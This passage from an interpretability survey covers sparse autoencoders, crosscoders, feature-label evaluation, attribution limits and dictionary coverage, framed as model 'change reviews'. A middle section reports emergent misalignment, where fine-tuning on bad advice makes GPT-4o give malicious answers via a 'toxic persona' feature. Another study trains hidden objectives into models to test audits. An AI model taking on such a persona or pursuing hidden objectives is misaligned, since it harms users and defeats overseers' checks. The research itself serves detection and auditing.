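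In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features through training. They trained a single SAE on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from later stages of its reinforcement learning, so each latent had the same direction throughout. Only about ten features in a late layer changed substantially. The ones that became more active mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step or the edges of a formula.

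The researchers then added these features' directions to the original model. When only correctly formatted answers counted, its accuracy rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after training. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly. Overall, they estimate that this steering recovers around 80 per cent of the gain from training.

A person can review ten records by hand, but this was a short training run. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 more steps, accuracy measured without regard to format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so the model was also solving more problems. Models trained on a much larger scale may need a new catalogue. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes new SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and reports early signs that R1 differs qualitatively from models without reasoning training.

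### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the old model has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates. Training a second SAE on the new model doesn't solve this, because its latents would differ from the first one's even if the model had not changed. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and others introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models.

A crosscoder's encoder reads the activation vectors of both models for the same token and gives each latent a single activation. Each latent has two directions, one for each model:

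base model: **x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

chat model: **x̂**′ = **b**′ + *f*₁**d**′₁ + *f*₂**d**′₂ + …

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the directions can have any length. If a latent is useless for rebuilding the base model's vectors, training should shrink its base direction to nearly zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by comparing the two lengths:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖**d**′‖ − ‖**d**‖) / max(‖**d**′‖, ‖**d**‖)]

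The value is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies latents with values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, above 0.9 as chat-only, and below 0.1 as base-only.

This would be close to ideal for a change review, because the chat-only latents would be the new parts. But Minder and colleagues found that many of them are artifacts of the original training objective, which adds a penalty of λ*f*(‖**d**‖ + ‖**d**′‖) for each latent. This penalty causes two problems.

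The penalty can erase a feature that is weak in the base model. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.4. Representing the feature fully in the base model adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.2² = 0.04. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, so the feature looks as if fine-tuning created it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

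The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of λ*f*(1 + 1) = 2λ*f*. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent, and the crosscoder may record one unchanged feature as a deletion and an addition. The researchers found such pairs with identical directions.

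To detect both problems, they measure how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They find the factor β by which to multiply the latent's contribution so that it best fits those activations, find a second β for the chat model's activations, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. Running the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which problem is responsible.

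In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most failed this test. The proposed correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK's limit on the number of active latents. A feature split across two latents then takes up two places instead of one, so training favours a single shared latent. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only latents passed the test.

The researchers also added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Of the top BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, while the other half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, Δ did not identify the latents that mattered. The genuine chat-only latents include one for users stating something false and several for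 different reasons to refuse.

Even a corrected crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Over full answers, its reconstruction error also contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its latents did. A change review based on chat-only latents alone would therefore be incomplete.

How much a model's features change also depends on the kind of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers. Supervised fine-tuning added many specialised features and suppressed many old ones, while reinforcement learning added few. Artefacts could inflate the count of new features, but they would explain the difference only if they affected supervised fine-tuning much more than reinforcement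 learning.

### A change review at OpenAI

The clearest example of a change review comes from OpenAI, although its researchers did not call it one. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about topics such as health and car maintenance, then looked for features that could explain it.

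The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on one layer of GPT-4o using part of its pre-training data. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these latents, and adjusted the strength for the most promising ones so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. From these, they chose the ten latents with the strongest control over misbehaviour.

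The most effective latent was number 10 in the ranking, labelled "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several other latents concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while a latent for satire did.

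The old record remained useful after this change. The latent's label still made sense after fine-tuning, but its activation on the same questions had changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this, since it identified the directions involved before any fine-tuning. A record that stored the latent's average activation on a fixed set of prompts would let a reviewer detect such a change by rerunning those prompts.

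This signal can appear before the misbehaviour. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and at 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that triggered it, and compared the model before and after a brief, narrow round of training. A reviewer of an ordinary update would have none of these advantages. Wang's team partly addressed this by ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But a reviewer would have to pick out those four from the other 96 without a test of misbehaviour to narrow the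 list.

The result also holds for models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. Features for the model's identity as an assistant became less active after the harmful fine-tuning, so a review should look for decreases in feature activity as well as increases.

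### Carrying records to a new network

When a developer trains a successor from scratch, a direction copied from the old record would be meaningless in the new network, even if both networks had learned the same feature. Comparing separately trained SAEs exaggerates the difference between the networks, because Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs for the same network differ in many of their features.

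Researchers can instead translate one network's activations into the other's. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of translation that Mangal and colleagues used to map activations into CLIP's space, and used it to move SAEs between language models of different sizes. They concluded that small and large models represent text in highly similar ways. Starting from a translated SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model.

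In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single list of latents for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and directions, but latent 1,207 is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs. This shows that a common list is possible. It doesn't show that the models would have arrived at the same features independently, because training pushed them to agree.

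The labels carried over between models better than the effects did. Labels that clearly fitted a latent in at least one model had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four, but only 17.2 per cent of latents had such a label. Latents whose labels scored well in one model usually scored well in the others, with a correlation of about 0.93. The correlation was only 0.37 for scores of whether a latent's effect matched its label. Two models can therefore have a feature for the same thing and use it differently, so the record for a successor model needs its own intervention tests.

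A developer can also add a new model without changing the dictionary, by training only that model's encoder and directions. Ognev and colleagues did this with the chat version of the Llama model and with Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a different company. In both cases, the reconstruction was as good as with an SAE trained for that model alone. All these models are small, and the researchers tested only one chat model.

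A fixed dictionary still leaves out any new features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) addresses this by fitting a new model to an existing catalogue and analysing the remainder separately. To test the method, the researchers trained three hidden objectives into each of two models that had not contributed to the catalogue. In all six cases, the top-ranked latent in the remainder corresponded to the hidden objective.

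If the bank replaced its loan model, it could use the record of a latent for nationality to look for a counterpart in the new model. The label and the test applications would still be useful. The bank would have to find the direction again, set a new threshold, and measure how removing the feature changes the loan score.

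## Does the description match what the feature does?

A feature record describes when a feature is active and what effect it has. Either description can be right when the other is wrong. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of a 2023 paper with the same title, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" fits both cases, but changing the neuron's activation would affect the output differently in each.

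### Labels written and scored by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling of neurons. They gave GPT-4 excerpts in which a neuron of GPT-2 XL was strongly active, and it generated a short label for the neuron. Using only this label, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of test excerpts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, however, and labels written by people were still better than GPT-4's.

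Predicting every activation is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions about SAE features. In detection, a language model is given the label and a passage, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens, and the model predicts whether these are the tokens on which the feature is active. Detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about $18,700 for predicting activations token by token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates a roughly 150-fold saving over the 2023 method, partly because open models can be used.

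Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. The ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by activation prediction (0.60) and detection (0.59). By then, labels from Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as labels written by a person.

### Precision and recall

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "academic citations". In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 100 fit the label. The feature is active on 80 tokens, of which 60 fit.

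| | Fits the label | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Feature inactive | 40 | 9,880 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of tokens activating the feature that fit the label, here 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the feature, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Templeton and colleagues use much the same measures, which they call specificity and sensitivity. The label and the feature agree on 99.4 per cent of all tokens, but this is weak evidence for the label because the feature is inactive on nearly all of them. Even a label for something that never occurs in the sample would agree with the feature on 99.2 per cent.

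A good score should fall if someone makes a correct label too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took a concept that matched a neuron and ran two tests. In one, they randomly removed half of the examples counted as fitting the concept. In the other, they doubled the number of those examples by adding random ones. In the citations example, these tests would give roughly the following figures, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

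| Label | Tokens that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| Too narrow | 50 | 37.5% | 60% | 46% |
| Too broad | 200 | 75% | 30% | 43% |

Precision alone does not detect a label that is too broad, and recall alone does not detect one that is too narrow. Only five measures passed both tests, including F1 and the ordinary correlation between activation and concept. The most common check, showing people the examples that activate the feature most strongly and asking whether the label fits, measures only precision, so it cannot detect a label that is too broad.

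The choice of test text matters as much as the formula. Bills and colleagues saved money by testing each label on a few excerpts with very strong activations and a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation no longer passed their checks with this mix. To see why, suppose a test in the citations example uses the 80 active tokens and 80 random inactive ones. Only 40 of the 9,920 inactive tokens fit the label, so the test includes about 0.3 of them on average. Measured recall is then over 99 per cent, although true recall is 60 per cent. Detection has the same problem because it usually compares similar numbers of active and inactive passages.

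*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a stricter design. Two language models write labels and test each other's on articles that weren't used to write them. In some of the test passages, the latent being tested is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. The label "punctuation" for a semicolon feature might pass a test against random text but would probably fail against passages full of commas.

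### Labels that are too broad and too narrow

Even the best labels from 2023 did badly when researchers looked for both kinds of error. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the label.

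The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the text that fitted their labels (recall, as defined above), and only 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted the labels (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a better F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

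Some labels are too vague to test properly. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. More than 30 per cent of the labels from 2023 contain "related to". Two reviewers could disagree about which tokens fit such a label and so calculate different precision for the same neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. For a feature that tracks spelling or punctuation, an engineer could already write the label as a search pattern.

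In Paulo and colleagues' tests, SAE features got higher label scores than neurons, though their labels still depended on which examples were used to write them. Labels written from only the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out text on which the feature was inactive, but they often missed text on which it was weakly active. A team that also tests its labels only on the strongest activations will not detect these misses. Labels written from the full range of activations covered more of the text with weak activations, but some became too broad to mean much.

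### Labels that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) found neurons whose apparent meaning depended on which texts they searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. When they searched questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia were about historical events, many beginning with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

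Across four datasets, the 25 neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, and each pattern would have made a convincing label. Random directions produced patterns just as readily, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit. The patterns differed between datasets partly because BERT's activation vectors for the four datasets lie in largely separate regions, so the furthest points in any direction come from a different cluster of similar sentences in each dataset. Annotators also differed in how easily they saw patterns, with one finding an average of 1.6 per set of sentences and another 0.56.

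Current scores have a related weakness. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored SAE features of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time, to calculate how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between the features. The results below are for detection, the most stable of the four scores they tried.

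| What changed between runs | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 15% | 41% |
| The random choice of examples from one collection | 18% | 7% |
| The model that wrote the label | 75% | 85% |
| The wording of the label | 82% | 93% |

Most of the variation in feature scores was noise from the random choice of examples. The ten best-scoring features in one run overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Yet Pythia's average score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An average can describe a whole catalogue fairly well even when individual scores are close to arbitrary. These results do not prove that every label is unreliable, because they would also appear if the features' true scores were all similar.

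Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human judgments in 2024, was unreliable in every condition of this study, even when only the label's wording changed. The two studies used different scoring models and different SAEs, so fuzzing's reliability may depend heavily on such details. Van der Ben and colleagues advise researchers to report the texts, how many examples they chose and how they chose them, the number of random draws, the labelling model, and at least one measure of stability. A feature record could include all of this in a few lines.

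*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to find out why labels fail. It collects labels from three language models for each of 16,384 latents and scores every label in three ways. There is no correct label to compare with, so it treats agreement as a sign of reliability, while accepting that the models may share biases. Experts review selected latents, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. Rewriting can fix a label that misses a shared prefix, or the topic or tone of the examples, but no label will help if the latent is active on texts with nothing in common, because the fault is then in the SAE.

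A single phrase may also be too little to describe a feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that sorts strongly activating texts into five clusters and labels each one, which would suit neuron 221. *SAGE* (2025) uses several GPT-5 agents to write and review each label, but compares the results with Neuronpedia's labels on only 10 features per layer. Other tools write a new description for each activation instead of using fixed labels.

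### Attribution to an internal unit

Unlike these scores, attribution concerns what a feature causes, but in a nonlinear network the output's sensitivity to a latent changes as the latent's activation grows. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the sensitivity across activation levels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods developed to explain individual decisions.

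The analyst chooses a baseline input **x**′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input **x**. For an output *F*, the score of input *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ) dα

where the gradient is taken at the point **x**′ + α(**x** − **x**′). The scores of all the inputs add up to *F*(**x**) − *F*(**x**′), a property called completeness.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended the method to internal units in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). They count only the part of each input's influence that passes through the unit *y*, and call the total its conductance:

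Cond(*y*) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ) dα

The conductances of all the units in a layer also add up to *F*(**x**) − *F*(**x**′).

Suppose a pedestrian detector has one unit for legs and one for torsos. Its alarm level is the sum of their activations, capped at 2. As a photograph fades in from black, the legs unit rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the torso unit from 0 to 3. The alarm reaches 2 when the photograph is half faded in, and further increases in the units have no effect on it. By then the legs unit has contributed 0.5 to the alarm and the torso unit 1.5, and these contributions are their conductances.

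| Unit | Gradient at the full photograph | Conductance | Fall in the alarm when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Torso | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both | – | 2 | 2 |

All these numbers are correct. The gradient is zero because a slightly stronger or weaker leg signal would not change the alarm. Conductance measures how the alarm built up from the black image. Removing the legs unit has no effect because the torso unit alone is enough to reach the limit. If a record reported only single removals, a reviewer might conclude that the detector ignores legs. The melanoma network had a similar problem on a larger scale, because redness still reached the output after the researchers removed the neurons labelled for it. An effect field is therefore more informative if it also gives the result of removing related features together.

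### What attribution cannot establish

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps changed when they scrambled an image network's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards, or retrained networks on images with shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp pictures, gave nearly the same picture after the later layers had become random. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, can produce similar pictures. Lago and colleagues later used the same kind of weight-scrambling test on heatmaps.

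A method that fails these checks is unsuitable for finding out what a network learned or for tracing a fault to its training data. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change when the weights change and still be wrong. Labels need the same kind of check, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that features of an untrained GPT-2 could also get high label scores.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties. For a sufficiently rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how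 the output responds to small changes in a feature from its present value.

This can happen in a model with a single feature *z*. Suppose one such model outputs *z* and another outputs 3*z* − 2*z*². Both outputs are 0 at the baseline *z* = 0 and 1 at the actual value *z* = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in *z* from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second, whose slope there is −1.

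The theorems exclude relying on the scores alone for three purposes:

- predicting whether a change in the feature would raise or lower the output;
- deciding whether the model depends on a suspected spurious feature;
- advising someone which input to change, and in which direction, to get a different decision.

A bank could therefore not use integrated gradients alone to tell a rejected applicant what to change. It could still use the scores to divide up the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline's, because completeness guarantees that the scores add up to that difference. The theorems do not cover plain gradients, which do not satisfy completeness. Plain gradients distinguish the two outputs above, but only for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly with the feature changed.

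These results concern inputs, but *z* could equally be the activation of a latent from which later layers compute the output. Conductance would then also be 1 in both cases. It can suggest which latents to examine, but only an intervention can show what raising or removing one does.

### Describing a feature by its effect

Huang and colleagues used interventions to test whether the 2023 labels identified the neurons that matter. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it has for the year 2000 should change the model's answer to 2001. Across tasks on numbers, verbs and places, replacing the activations of neurons with relevant labels mostly had no more effect than replacing those of random neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the concept had much larger effects, so the model had relevant neurons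 that the labels hadn't identified. Huang and colleagues found no case where changing a single neuron was enough.

Some features are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but activates on text that has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Across the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. A low label score may therefore mean that the record describes what activates the feature when it should describe what the feature does.

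Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead gave a language model information about the feature's effect on the output. One method uses a single matrix multiplication to find the tokens that the feature's direction favours and disfavours, much like the lists on Neuronpedia. The other raises the feature's activation on 32 short random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

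The researchers tested separately whether each label matched the feature's input and its output. For the input, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model being studied wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

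Labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall, but even the best of these failed to identify the effects of many features. They passed the output test about 66 per cent of the time for SAE features taken from the state passed between layers, and 45 to 50 per cent of the time for features inside the layers' blocks of neurons.

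One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and it promotes words about war. Combining these descriptions suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Among 100 features whose labels passed both tests, the activation and output labels were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output label was more general or added a different aspect. An engineer who copied the activation label into the effect field would often leave something out.

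The researchers also used the output descriptions to write new prompts for Gemma 2 2B features that Neuronpedia listed as never active. The prompts activated 62 per cent of such features in the state between layers and 9 per cent of those inside the neuron blocks. Most of the successful prompts were just the marker that opens a text, followed by a single token. A feature may therefore be recorded as "dead" only because the dataset lacked the right input.

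The input test is lenient, since a label passes with any difference in the averages. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that test sentences written from a label include only what the label mentions. If a feature responds to all cats but is labelled "black cats", sentences about black cats will activate it and the label will pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. Even so, newer labelling methods such as *SAEExplainer* (2026) use both tests.

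### Which fields engineers can test now

For an SAE feature in a model whose weights are available, an engineer can already test several fields of the record.

| Field | Test and measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rule | Recalculate activations from the SAE's file and check that they match | Does not test the label |
| Label | Precision, recall and F1 on new text, with several random samples and similar inactive passages | Someone must judge what fits the label |
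| Effect | Change in the output when the feature is removed or raised to stated strengths, compared with random features | Other features may compensate |
| Description of the effect | Share of trials in which a judge matches it to the altered text | Noisy |
| Tested range | The same label test on a different kind of text | Covers only the texts tried |
| Known errors | Examples of active tokens that do not fit and fitting tokens on which the feature is inactive | Rare errors may not appear |

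Even perfect precision and recall would not rule out leakage of the kind found in concept bottleneck models.

Recall often takes the most work to measure, because someone has to find text that fits the label whether or not the feature is active. Estimating a recall of 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 92 fitting tokens. If the label fits one token in 2,000, a person or language model has to check about 184,000 tokens for that one feature. Writing examples that fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did, takes far less work, but they will include only the forms of the concept that the writer thinks of.

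## How much of the network does a catalogue cover?

Suppose the bank searches a catalogue of its loan model for "nationality" and finds nothing. The model may not represent nationality, or the catalogue may have missed it. To judge which is more likely, the bank needs to know how much the catalogue leaves out. Coverage matters most to the argument for listing every feature, since one missing deception feature would defeat it.

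Researchers measure coverage in three main ways. The first is variance explained, which compares the SAE's errors with how much the activation vectors vary to begin with:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²) ÷ (average of ‖**x** − **m**‖²)

where **m** is the average activation vector. The second is the loss in prediction quality when the network has to continue from the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activation vectors. The third starts from concepts that the network demonstrably knows and counts how many have a latent of their own.

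### When one direction dominates the variance

Suppose the first neuron in the two-neuron layer has a variance of 999 and the second a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first neuron perfectly and ignores the second explains 99.9 per cent of the variance, but its dictionary omits everything the network represents with the second neuron.

Some real language models come close to this. They produce a few enormous activations, often at the first token of a text, so most of the variance can lie along a single direction. In the middle layers of ten models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that one direction accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. An SAE usually rebuilds this direction almost perfectly. If its share of the variance is *w*, then

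unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall ÷ (1 − *w*)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the usual score understated the unexplained share by a factor of about 890. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the factor is only about 2.1. Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem for Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen the share is still 99.7 per cent.

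Across the models tested, the SAEs left 12 to 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent for the other models. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens, so larger ones may do better.

Even a corrected score would not show that the dictionary contains the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started SAEs with random directions and kept each one close to its starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary ones. The restricted SAEs also came close on label scores, detecting known concepts and editing the model's output.

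The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. But few of their directions could match a true feature closely, and the score for variance explained hardly reflected this.

### What the network loses when it runs on the reconstruction

Prediction quality seems closer to what a reviewer wants to know, because it counts errors according to how much they matter to the network. Researchers often report it as the share of the loss recovered:

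share recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) ÷ (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the network's ordinary loss, *L*ₛ is its loss with the SAE's reconstructions, and *L*₀ is its loss when every activation at that point is zero. Setting all the activations to zero damages the network so badly that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.18 and 12, the SAE recovers 98.2 per cent, but a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.18 can turn a strong language model into a much weaker one.

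In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. This drop in performance came from replacing the activations at a single layer. A catalogue of the whole network would need dictionaries for many layers, and their errors could accumulate.

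More recent figures look better but are hard to interpret. In tests that Ghosh and colleagues published in October 2026, SAEs recovered between 98.2 and 99.7 per cent of the loss. Some of the best had about 1,900 latents active per token, too many for a reviewer to follow. One SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5 per cent, and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7 per cent, so the score barely reflects how few features such dictionaries share.

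### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Counting how many known concepts have a latent avoids these problems of scale. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and many of the streets in them, then searched their largest dictionary for latents representing the boroughs. For each borough, they gave the model a short prompt that mentioned it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label singled out the borough. The researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

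To find out why some concepts are missing, the researchers repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. How often a concept appeared in the text largely determined whether it had a latent. In all three of their dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of being included was slightly below

1 ÷ (number of live latents)

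The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to be included. Including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, some 85 times as many. If an SAE needs a certain number of examples to learn each concept, the training text would have to grow in proportion.

This is a problem for anyone looking for rare dangers. If a phrase that makes a model misbehave occurs far less often than once in a billion tokens, even a dictionary many times larger than any in the study would probably have no latent for it. There may be an easier solution for dangers that people can name in advance. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAEs' training text or the one in the model's, because the two texts were so similar. If it is the one in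 the SAEs' text, a bank worried about nationality could add more text about nationality.

A dictionary's reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. The network could still use the information, and a reviewer could in principle find it, but not by searching the labels for "New York City".

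Gao and colleagues ran a broader test of known concepts, using 61 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they searched the dictionary for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally had latents that predicted the answers better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a network to have. The test also can't show whether a dictionary is missing concepts that nobody thought to include in the tasks.

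### Can larger dictionaries remove the remainder?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether the part of the activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild has any structure. Using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they tried to predict this error from the activation vector with a linear formula.

A layer with three neurons shows why this would be informative. If no latent's direction uses the third neuron, the error is that neuron's activation, and a linear formula predicts it perfectly. The formula would fail if the error were random noise. So when the error is easy to predict, the SAE may be missing whole directions that a better dictionary could include.

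About half of the error was predictable in this way, although the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with predictions often explaining at least 90 per cent of its variance. Large and small SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same tokens, so a bigger dictionary does not fill the gaps at random.

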